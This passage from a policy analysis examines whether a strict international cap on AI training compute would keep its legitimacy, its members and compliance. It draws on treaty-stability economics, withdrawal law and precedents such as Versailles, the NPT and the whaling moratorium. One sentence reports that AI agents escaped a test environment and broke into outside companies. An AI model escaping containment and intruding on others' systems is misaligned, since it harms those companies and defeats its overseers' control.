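A cap expressed in FLOP is highly determinate, since a run either exceeds 10^24 FLOP or does not. But Franck also noted that very clear rules, which he called "idiot rules", are easy to apply but produce absurd results in some cases, and each absurd result reduces respect for the rule. A subtler rule avoids this but needs an interpreter whom everyone trusts. MIRI's draft combines a plain number with exemptions that the technical body grants, so its legitimacy would depend largely on that body.

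Coherence looks harder to achieve, because states that already have models trained above the ceiling could go on using them while the rest could not train their own. The governments without such models might see that as a double standard. The draft would also give the first seats on the executive council to the United States and China, which might reassure those two countries but reduce the others' trust.

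Franck's observation has another possible explanation. States choose most of the treaties they join, so they may obey mainly because they agreed only to what they already intended to do. A low cap would require the leading AI states to give up something they want very much, and routine compliance with postal or aviation rules is weak evidence of how they would respond.

### How doubt would weaken enforcement

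Sunshine and Tyler's *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* examined three ways the public can support the police: obeying the law, cooperating with officers, and backing policies that give the police more power. A compute cap would need all three kinds of support. Developers would have to comply, employees would have to report breaches, and legislatures would have to fund inspectors and give them access to data centres.

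Small losses at each stage of enforcement compound. In the earlier example, ten developers face an expected penalty of 12 billion dollars, from a 50 per cent chance of a 24 billion fine. Suppose doubts about the cap make employees less willing to report breaches, and the chance of detection falls to 40 per cent. If prosecutors then take up only three-quarters of the cases and courts impose two-thirds of the fine, the expected penalty falls to 4.8 billion.

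| Cap (FLOP) | Developers that comply, penalty 12 billion | Developers that comply, penalty 4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 | 4 |
| 10^25 | 6 | 2 |
| 10^24 | 4 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that it matters whether people think the cap is justified, even if every developer cares only about money. If doubts grow as the cap falls, a lower cap reduces compliance because obeying it costs more and the penalty for breaking it shrinks.

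AI employees have shown that they will organise against a government demand they think is wrong. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Because they wanted tighter limits, they might well report a secret training run, although signing a letter is less risky than reporting one's employer.

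Politicians are divided. In September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that a coordinated slowdown is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The president opposes any international regulation of AI, and Congress would have to approve the money.

### How a treaty could fail inside China

A cap could fail in China even after the national government had signed up to it. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down training runs or dissolve companies. Such independence is hard to sustain in a one-party state, where central and local government and favoured companies can all put pressure on a regulator. Chinese AI regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow political priorities,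 so enforcement is selective. Under a treaty, a regulator might overlook one under-reported training run, then accept a test on which a company had deliberately made its model look weak, and end up covering for the developer.

Local governments have their own reasons to ignore violations, because officials are promoted for delivering growth and investment, and a leading AI company brings both. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing bypassed them and sent its own inspection teams. Several provinces now support AI companies and data centres as regional champions, and could shield them in the same way.

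Companies could also exploit weak internal oversight. The retailer Pinduoduo released apps that used flaws in Android to collect excessive user data and interfere with rivals' apps, and its oversight bodies lacked the independence and expertise to stop it. An AI developer with similar oversight could train several models under the cap, pass an audit of the paperwork for each, and then combine them into a more capable model.

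These failures could happen even if no one in Beijing wanted the treaty to fail, and Beijing could prevent many of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside two national bodies within Party-led ministries. That arrangement relies on technical competence and outside checks instead of political independence. Party committees inside technology companies could also help enforce the cap if their members believed in it. Central control would help as long as the leadership was convinced the cap was justified. Otherwise it would be a serious weakness, because no independent court or regulator could insist on compliance.

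These are inferences from pollution, nuclear and consumer-technology regulation, and nobody has tested them on an AI treaty. An American state that depended on a large data centre for jobs and tax revenue would have similar reasons to be lenient, so the problem is not limited to China.

### What AI employees, experts and the public believe

The best evidence about the people who would have to work under a cap is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A copy of the list of signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir made on 28 July (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.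 The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

Their request was modest. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The letter was about how quickly AI systems take over AI research, and it proposed no limit on training compute.

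Seventy signers added comments, which differ widely. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic thought the current pace was not yet dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, objected that many proposals for a pause concentrate power in a few hands. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that signing did not mean agreement.

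Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, came closest to addressing a cap. She wanted any framework to be based on measured risk and to avoid "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real danger and hold back innovation. Someone who shares her view could support international limits in general and still see MIRI's FLOP ceiling as the sort of threshold she warned against.

Many signers also made their support conditional on what others did. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would do better if both cooperated. Signers who think this way might accept even a strict cap if they trusted that it would be enforced.

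The letter is limited evidence because the signers chose to sign and may not be typical of their colleagues. All but 18 worked for four American companies, so the list is no guide to what developers in China think. Almost a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. Their reasons are unknown, but a regulator that hoped for reports of illegal training runs would probably have to protect its informants' identities. Opinion may also shift as memories of the Hugging Face attack fade. Willison (2026) describes an industry open letter from earlier that month defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Its supporters might resist MIRI's separate ceiling on further tuning of existing models.

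Support among experts also depends on what they are asked. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 per cent agreed that the leading laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That survey, from 2023 or earlier, concerned a pause that begins after a danger is found. A cap forbids a training run above the limit before anyone can check the model for dangers, so an expert could consistently support such a pause and oppose a cap.

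Public campaigns go further than the employees did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the public agrees. The call also didn't name a compute limit, so a signatory could still reject a cap of 10^24 FLOP because it would also forbid models that fall far short of superintelligence.

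## Why would states stay out of a strict treaty, or leave it?

Companies and local officials can evade a cap that binds their country, but a national government that thinks a treaty too strict can lawfully refuse to join. If it does join, it can usually withdraw later by giving notice. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties. They find that demanding treaties tend to keep few members, and that a less demanding treaty can sometimes achieve more.

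### When a treaty is stable

In the standard model, each country first decides whether to join and then how much to pollute. Members do whatever is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Finus (2004) explains in *Modesty Pays* that stable treaties in this model are usually small and improve little on having no treaty. In a common version, at most three countries take part, according to Harstad's (2024) survey of the field, *On International Cooperation*.

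Treaties stay small in the model because outsiders enjoy the cleaner air without making the emissions cuts that members make. The temptation to leave also grows with membership, because when members act for the good of the group, each has to cut more as the group gets larger.

Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty may pay!*, developed Finus's question of what would happen if treaty members deliberately chose a less ambitious target than the one best for the group. They concluded that modest targets can bring in more members and make a treaty more successful overall, though never as successful as full cooperation.

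One of the cases Finus analyses can be illustrated with ten identical countries, each able to hold back from some harmful activity. Each unit of restraint is worth 1 to every country, whoever provides it. Providing an amount a costs a country a²/2, so each further unit costs it roughly a. A country acting alone stops when the next unit would cost more than the 1 it gets back, so it provides 1, and the total without a treaty is 10.

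A country's payoff is the total restraint minus the cost of its own restraint. One more unit of restraint is therefore worth 1 to each member of a treaty, or n to all n members together. If the members maximise their joint gain, each provides n units, which can be called full ambition. At half ambition each provides n/2, and other levels scale in the same way.

| Treaty | Members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff to a member | Payoff to a member that leaves | Payoff to an outsider |
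|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 | – | – | 9.5 |
| Full ambition | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 50% ambition | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 | 17 | 21.5 |
| 35% ambition | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.88 | 28.85 | – |
| Full ambition, all ten members (unstable) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | – |

The last row shows why full cooperation is unstable. Each of the ten countries provides 10 units of restraint and receives 50. If one leaves, the other nine cut theirs to 9 each, and the leaver receives 82 at a cost of 0.5. The remaining members have the same incentive, so countries keep leaving until three are left. A member then does equally well by staying or leaving. An outsider that became the fourth member would get 14 instead of 15.5, so none joins.

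At half of full ambition, six countries stay and total restraint rises to 22. At 35 per cent of full ambition, all ten stay, by a narrow margin, and total restraint is 35.

Loosening the target only a little would make matters worse, however. At 80 per cent ambition the treaty still has just three members, who now do less, and the total falls to 14.2. Finus calculates that if a strict treaty with three members already exists, the target has to drop to about 65 per cent before any outsider gains by joining. A treaty with too loose a target also achieves less than it could. At 20 per cent all ten countries join but provide only 2 units each, for a total of 20. For this case, Finus advises lowering the target only until every country joins.

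Even the best stable treaty achieves only about a third of what full cooperation would, and that share shrinks as the number of countries grows. With 100 countries, a treaty including all of them could sustain at most about 3.7 units each, or 371 in total, compared with 10,000 under full cooperation.

### Cheating, delegation and members' benefits

The example assumes that countries that join also keep their promises. Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, object that keeping them is not in a member's own interest. Harstad likewise treats joining and complying as separate problems. After deciding once to join, a country decides every day whether to comply, and if it cheats, it can expect the others to keep their promises until they discover the cheating.

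In the six-member treaty, a member that secretly provides 1 unit instead of 3 gets a payoff of 19.5, compared with 17.5 if it complies. Leaving openly would give it 17, because the other members would see it go and relax their own efforts. Without inspections, a state in this model would therefore prefer concealed training to withdrawal. Modest targets do not remove the temptation to cheat. Cheating raises a member's payoff by 2 in both the three-member and the six-member treaty, and by slightly more than 3 in the ten-member one.

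Spycher and Winkler also consider governments that appoint officials to act for them. If a government joins a modest treaty and then appoints an official to set its emissions, it gains by choosing someone who worries about pollution more than it does, because the other members must take part of that official's concern into account. If every government does this, the modest treaty becomes as demanding as a strict one, and membership shrinks again. But if the officials also decide whether to join, a sufficiently modest treaty attracts every country and achieves full cooperation by the governments' own standards. A cap negotiated as a compromise could therefore become stricter or looser in practice, depending on whom governments put in charge of it and when.

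Another way to keep members is to give them something that outsiders cannot have. Finus doubted that this would work for large environmental treaties, because it is hard to shut a country out of trade or defence agreements for polluting. Outsiders may also lose some reputation, but this did not stop the United States from abandoning the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

Excluding non-members from a treaty's benefits could be easier for AI, because few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where these were not enough. In the ten-country example, a benefit reserved for members would have to be worth 31.5 to each country to keep all ten in a treaty at full ambition. At half ambition,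 a benefit worth 3.5 would be enough, and total restraint would reach 50. So a moderately strict treaty with a modest reward could do better than any treaty without one. The reward would have much less effect on the United States and China, since the United States designs most of the advanced chips and China has its own chip industry.

### What a good compliance record proves

Like Franck, a group of lawyers and political scientists including Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. In the early 1990s they concluded that breaches come mainly from vague wording, weak administration and events that governments cannot control. They recommended openness, technical help and clearer procedures for settling disputes, and regarded sanctions as costly and often unfair.

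Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, thought that states' record of complying with treaties proved much less than it seemed to. They imagined a school board member who cuts the music budget, hears few mistakes at later concerts and concludes that orchestras do not need rehearsals, without noticing that they are playing easier pieces. Governments also choose what they sign up to, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

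Downs and colleagues measured the "depth" of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them, and if one cheats, the other retaliates by abandoning the deal for a time. Two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5 per cent reduction. Deeper reductions need longer retaliation because the gain from cheating is larger. Even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a reduction greater than about 37 per cent.

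They found the same shallowness in real treaties. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, often cited as a model treaty, came before states ratified it.

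In trade, by contrast, governments agreed to stronger enforcement as they agreed to open their markets further. Under the old trade rules, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization now adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects.

Some deep treaties have held without much enforcement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut American and Soviet nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but note that the end of the Cold War had changed what the two governments wanted, so the reductions may have been a smaller sacrifice than they appear. Their evidence shows that compliance with shallow treaties is a poor guide to compliance with deep ones, though it does not prove that every deep treaty needs punishment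 for violations.

By this measure, a cap's depth differs from state to state. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be very deep for the United States and China, whose developers have already trained many models above it, and shallow for a state with no AI industry. If 150 states signed and complied, the compliance rate would be very high, but it would provide almost no evidence about the few states whose restraint mattered.

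### How far the theory applies to AI

In the pollution model, every country's restraint adds to the total benefit, whereas the danger from AI may depend mainly on the largest training runs. If only the single largest run matters, economists call this a weakest-link problem, because everyone's safety depends on whoever does least to protect it.

Suppose that each of the ten countries would carry out one run above the danger point unless it joined the treaty, and that each such run has a separate 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Without a treaty, the overall chance of catastrophe is 65 per cent. With three members it is 52 per cent, with six it is 34 per cent, and with nine it is 10 per cent. Each new member lowers the risk, but even one outsider leaves a substantial risk. If a single run above the danger point were certain to cause a catastrophe, a treaty with nine members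 would be no safer than one with three.

A pollution treaty that achieves a third of the ideal restraint still prevents some harm, but a cap on training compute set above the danger point may prevent almost none. If all ten countries joined because the cap allowed each of them one dangerous run, the chance of catastrophe would still be 65 per cent even with full compliance. Loosening the cap to win members therefore works only while it stays below the danger point, and nobody knows where that point is.

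States' reasons for leaving would also differ from those for leaving a pollution treaty, where a country that leaves still benefits from the other members' restraint. A country that trains a dangerous model exposes its own citizens to the catastrophe, so a government that believed in the danger would have reason to hold back even if no other country did. Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" for this reason, and regard the apparent gains from cheating as an illusion. A government that thinks the cap far too low believes the gains are real. The more its rivals hold back, the larger the military and commercial lead it expects to win by going ahead. Other members might then leave because they fear its lead, even if they consider the cap justified.

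The limit of about three members is less of a problem if only two or three states can train at the level in question. In the ten-country model, two countries can sustain full ambition on their own, three barely can, and four cannot. The United States and China might therefore keep to a strict cap between themselves as long as no other state could exceed it. But smaller runs need fewer chips, so more states can exceed a lower cap. A very low cap thus needs the cooperation of many more states, and according to the theory, membership would then unravel.

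The ban on nuclear weapons shows that which states join a treaty matters more than how many. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight arms-control and environmental regimes as precedents for an AI agreement. One of them, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, bans the weapons outright and has 95 signatories, but no state that possesses nuclear weapons has signed it.

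### The law of withdrawal

A state can leave a treaty in the ways the treaty allows. Where a treaty does not cover withdrawal, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules. At least thirteen of the convention's articles concern ending treaties, according to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012). The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

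Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, parties to a treaty with no exit clause are presumed to have no right to withdraw, unless they meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A party that does have the right must give at least twelve months' notice. A cap whose drafters left out an exit clause to make it look permanent would probably fall under the presumption against withdrawal.

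Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to escape a treaty on building dams. A government that had come to believe a cap was too strict would have a weaker case than Hungary did, since everybody signing such a treaty would expect opinions about AI danger to change. Finke thinks Article 62 is most likely to apply if a non-party gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties have. Even then, the argument might fail if the negotiators had discussed the possibility, as they almost certainly would.

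Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect. By default, a state also cannot leave part of a treaty and keep the rest, though some treaties allow exceptions, as the international whaling convention does for states that object to a new limit. Without such an exception, a government that wanted to escape only the FLOP ceiling would also have to give up inspections of its rivals.

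Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and MIRI's draft all use versions of this wording. The condition is weak because the departing state judges for itself whether the events qualify. The United States used a clause like this in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences for thirty years. President George W. Bush cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

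Negotiators include exit clauses partly to attract members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes these clauses as insurance, arguing that a state will join more readily if it knows it can leave when others do or when circumstances change. A long notice period protects the remaining members from a sudden departure. Exit terms vary a great deal (Huikuri 2023).

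| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | None | – |
| NPT | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Extraordinary events |
| Landmine ban | 6 months | No exit takes effect during an armed conflict the state is fighting |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Scher and colleagues' draft for AI | 12 months | Extraordinary events; the state gives up its AI chips |
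| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | One party's notice ended the treaty for all |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 12 months | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 years |

Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is short by historical standards. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit* had longer ones. Finke arrived at the figure by imagining a non-party that was far behind, obtained enough chips to train at the cap, and started to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to be free of the treaty before the non-party caught up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Without a capable non-party, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

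This reasoning depends on the cap being near the size of today's largest training runs. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a state outside the treaty would need only a few racks of chips and might not need to construct a building. It could then exceed the cap before a four-month notice period expired.

Scher and colleagues wanted to make leaving difficult, because they feared that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. During the twelve months, the departing state would hand control of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the executive council, or make them permanently unusable. It would then be outside the treaty, without the means to train large models. If it tried anyway, the remaining parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues say the handover goes further than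 any withdrawal clause they readily found.

In the ten-country example, this lowers the payoff from leaving until even a strict treaty is stable. But it also discourages states from joining. Withdrawal offers little protection to a government that doubts the cap, because it could escape the limit only by giving up its AI industry. Staying out would not be safe either, since MIRI's draft allows the same measures against non-parties. The terms also depend on the departing state's cooperation. The United States or China could give notice and keep its chips, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. For parties that worry about this, Scher and colleagues suggest stronger precautions, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

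### Three states or groups that left

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of five powers. It allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States, and many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start. A 1930 treaty extended the limits to smaller warships. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi pushed it through against the navy's objections, and an ultranationalist shot him later that year. Japan demanded equality in 1934. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired for all five powers at the end of 1936.

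Strictness was clearly part of Japan's complaint, but the ratio for battleships had been the same for twelve years, and Japan's ambitions had changed in that time. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 the government announced that it would leave the League of Nations, which had condemned the seizure. Japan now planned to expand in Asia, so it had more use for a large navy than when it signed the treaty in 1922. Japan had negotiated its own limits, unlike Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, but it still came to see them as a humiliation.

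Japan also cheated on the Washington treaty before leaving it. Downs and colleagues call the treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

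After Japan left, the other naval powers gave up their own limits in stages. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that restricted the size of warships but no longer their number. Two years later they raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say whether it was building larger ones. The outbreak of war ended the remaining limits.

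North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste, it announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and the following year agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for aid. That deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

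Inspections had become more thorough, though the treaty's central rule was no stricter. North Korea's government was already hiding activities from the inspectors, and once they came close it had to choose between letting them in and leaving the treaty. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the inspectors' agency. Its fear of the United States may have been genuine, since President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" a year earlier and was preparing to invade Iraq. Outsiders cannot tell how much that fear added to the government's existing desire for nuclear weapons.

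Finke counts 190 states in the NPT and finds that only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined. One likely reason no other party followed North Korea is that South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with most to fear, could rely on American nuclear protection instead of building their own weapons. Parties to an AI cap would need similar reassurance if a rival left to train above it. Under MIRI's draft, that reassurance would have to come from the threat of sabotage and force.

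The 1997 landmine ban forbids states to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland said it also planned to leave. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

The change in security was plainly decisive here, because the ban was as strict when these states joined as when they left. Finland and Poland had joined as recently as 2012. Since then Russia, which never joined, had invaded Ukraine and laid mines there on a vast scale. Strictness did affect how these states responded, because the convention allows no reservations and no stockpile beyond a few mines for training. A government that wanted a small defensive stock therefore had to leave.

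The five withdrew at almost the same time, and each exit made the next easier to defend at home. All of them border Russia or Belarus, while most of the convention's more than 160 parties had no such neighbour and stayed. A strict AI cap could face the same series of withdrawals if a capable state stayed outside it and started training above the limit. The parties that felt most threatened could leave within months of one another, even if none of them had objected to the cap when they signed.

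Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines but could not do so lawfully, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead, which the text does not provide for. A government that believed a rival was about to build superintelligence would probably disregard a twelve-month notice period and an obligation to surrender its chips in much the same way.

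## What happened to earlier limits that states judged too strict?

A state that thinks a limit is unjustified can stay in the treaty and cheat, claim a legal exemption or move the forbidden work abroad. Germany spent about fifteen years getting around the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, and three whaling nations found ways to keep hunting despite a ban that is now forty years old. By contrast, governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, and none of them left.

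### German arms after the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 abolished conscription in Germany and limited its army to 100,000 men, compared with a peacetime strength of around 800,000 in 1914. The treaty also banned tanks, military aircraft, poison gas and submarines, and left the navy with a few old battleships. An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission had the right to inspect barracks and factories.

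German politicians and the German public thought these terms too harsh and unjust. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*, parliament accepted them only after a long debate, under the threat of an Allied invasion and a continuing blockade. The treaty also presented Germany's disarmament as the first step towards a general limitation of armaments, but the victors made no comparable cuts. This gave Germans a further grievance, and it meant the rule lacked what Franck calls coherence.

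The army soon looked for places where the inspectors could not go. According to HistoryNet, its commander, General Hans von Seeckt, saw Russia as somewhere to make weapons in secret and tentatively approached the new Soviet government in early 1920. The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty and also regarded the Allies as its main threat. From the mid-1920s the two armies ran secret bases on Soviet soil. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* lists a flight school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, a base for armoured warfare and two chemical weapons sites. German and Soviet officers lived and trained together at these bases while engineers worked on new weapons and copied Western ones. The armoured base, Kama, was near Kazan on the Volga, and German officers trained there from 1929.

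In 1922 German shipyards moved their submarine work to the Netherlands, where they set up a design office in The Hague under a Dutch name. The office designed submarines for foreign navies, including those of Finland, Spain and Turkey. One of the boats built in Finland became the model for the first U-boats that Germany launched in 1935. This work let the designers keep their skills through the ban, and foreign customers paid for much of it.

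Germany also broke the limits at home. The general staff, which the treaty had dissolved, carried on under the name "Troop Office". The navy financed forbidden projects from a secret fund, which became public in 1927 after a film company the fund had invested in failed. In the first years of Hitler's rule the arms manufacturer Krupp disguised its mass production of tanks as tractor production, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg (October 1, 1935)*.

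The Allies found out about much of this. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the army's dealings with the Soviet Union, the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament, and the German government fell. But the Allies had just agreed to withdraw their inspectors, who left at the end of January 1927 as planned, and the secret bases grew rapidly after the scandal, according to War on the Rocks. Detection had turned out to be likely, but Germany faced almost no penalty for being caught. France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to enforce the treaty's reparations, at great expense, and neither wanted to do so again over violations such as a secret flight school.

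In March 1935 Hermann Göring revealed that Germany had an air force, and a week later Hitler brought back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent as large as its own, including submarines. By then many British politicians, who were supposed to help enforce the Treaty of Versailles, had come to share the German view that it was unfair.

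The limits still held German forces back for a long time. When Hitler took office in January 1933, the army was still close to its legal size and had no tank units, and the country had no working air force. Historians generally accept that the treaty delayed large-scale rearmament by a decade or more, though lack of money also held it back. They disagree more about how much time the secret work then saved. War on the Rocks describes the Soviet bases as central to developing the technology that Hitler's army later used. But the bases trained few people, with something over a hundred fighter pilots at Lipetsk and a few dozen tank officers at Kama. *German rearmament*, an encyclopedia article, says the Soviet ventures did not get very far because German companies hesitated to invest in them. Gustav Krupp later boasted that his firm had been ready to rearm Germany after only a short start-up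 period, but he had good reason to exaggerate to Hitler's government.

Germany took six and a half years to get from Hitler's appointment to the invasion of Poland. The secret designs and trained instructors probably shortened that period by a few years at most, though nobody can measure exactly how much. The limit therefore gave the Allies a good deal of time, which they mostly failed to use, even though Germany hated it and evaded it from the start.

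### Whaling under loose quotas

In 1946 the main whaling nations signed a convention to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way, and set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to run the convention. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, a study based partly on declassified Soviet reports, concludes that it was already clear in the commission's first decade that catch limits were too high and that many whale populations were shrinking.

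The Soviet Union secretly broke the whaling limits for three decades from 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that its fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them. The fleets reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Antarctic but killed 48,721, and they reported four southern right whales but killed 3,368. The Antarctic humpback population crashed, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close.

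Soviet whalers broke the limits to meet state production targets, not because they disputed the science. Planners set those targets without considering how many whales were left or what the quotas were, so a somewhat higher quota would probably have changed little. Many people at the IWC knew that the Soviet Union was cheating, though probably not on what scale, and the Soviet government opposed independent observers for years. The large-scale cheating ended when an observer scheme began in 1972, although some fleets falsified data for a few more years.

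Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015) conclude in *What's the catch?* that Japan, like the Soviet Union, systematically falsified its whaling data. They used the secret Soviet records to check Japan's reported catches of female sperm whales. It was illegal to kill females shorter than 11.6 metres. In 1968 and 1969, Japanese fleets in the North Pacific reported that 97.3 per cent of the females they killed were long enough, while the true Soviet figure for the same ocean and years was 6.6 per cent. Japan also reported catching up to 9.1 times as many legal-sized females per boat per day as the Soviet fleets did. That ratio fell to 3.5 after observers came aboard in 1972. The evidence is statistical, since no secret Japanese records have surfaced, but the drop is hard to explain except by falsification.

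False reports also misled the IWC about which limits to set. Soviet fleets were killing large numbers of undersized females and reporting many of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which were already badly depleted. An AI treaty body that relied on developers' own reports of their training runs could likewise loosen the wrong restriction.

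### The moratorium on commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority, according to Mongabay (2026), and WWF gives the vote as 25 to 7 with five abstentions. The commission presented the ban as temporary. It meant to assess whale stocks and then consider new catch limits, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Quitting the International Whaling Commission* (2018). In 1990 it kept the ban in place.

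The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, but Peru soon withdrew its objection. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut it out of American fishing grounds. Norway and the Soviet Union kept theirs, though the Soviet Union ended its commercial hunt in 1987.

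Norway used its objection most openly. It stopped commercial hunting after 1987, when it took 373 minke whales, and resumed in 1993. The IWC asked it to stop in 1995, 1996 and 1997. Its *Resolution 1998-1* (1998) noted that Norway had responded by raising its quota again, and asked once more. The commission could only ask because, as Mongabay points out, it has no power to enforce its decisions.

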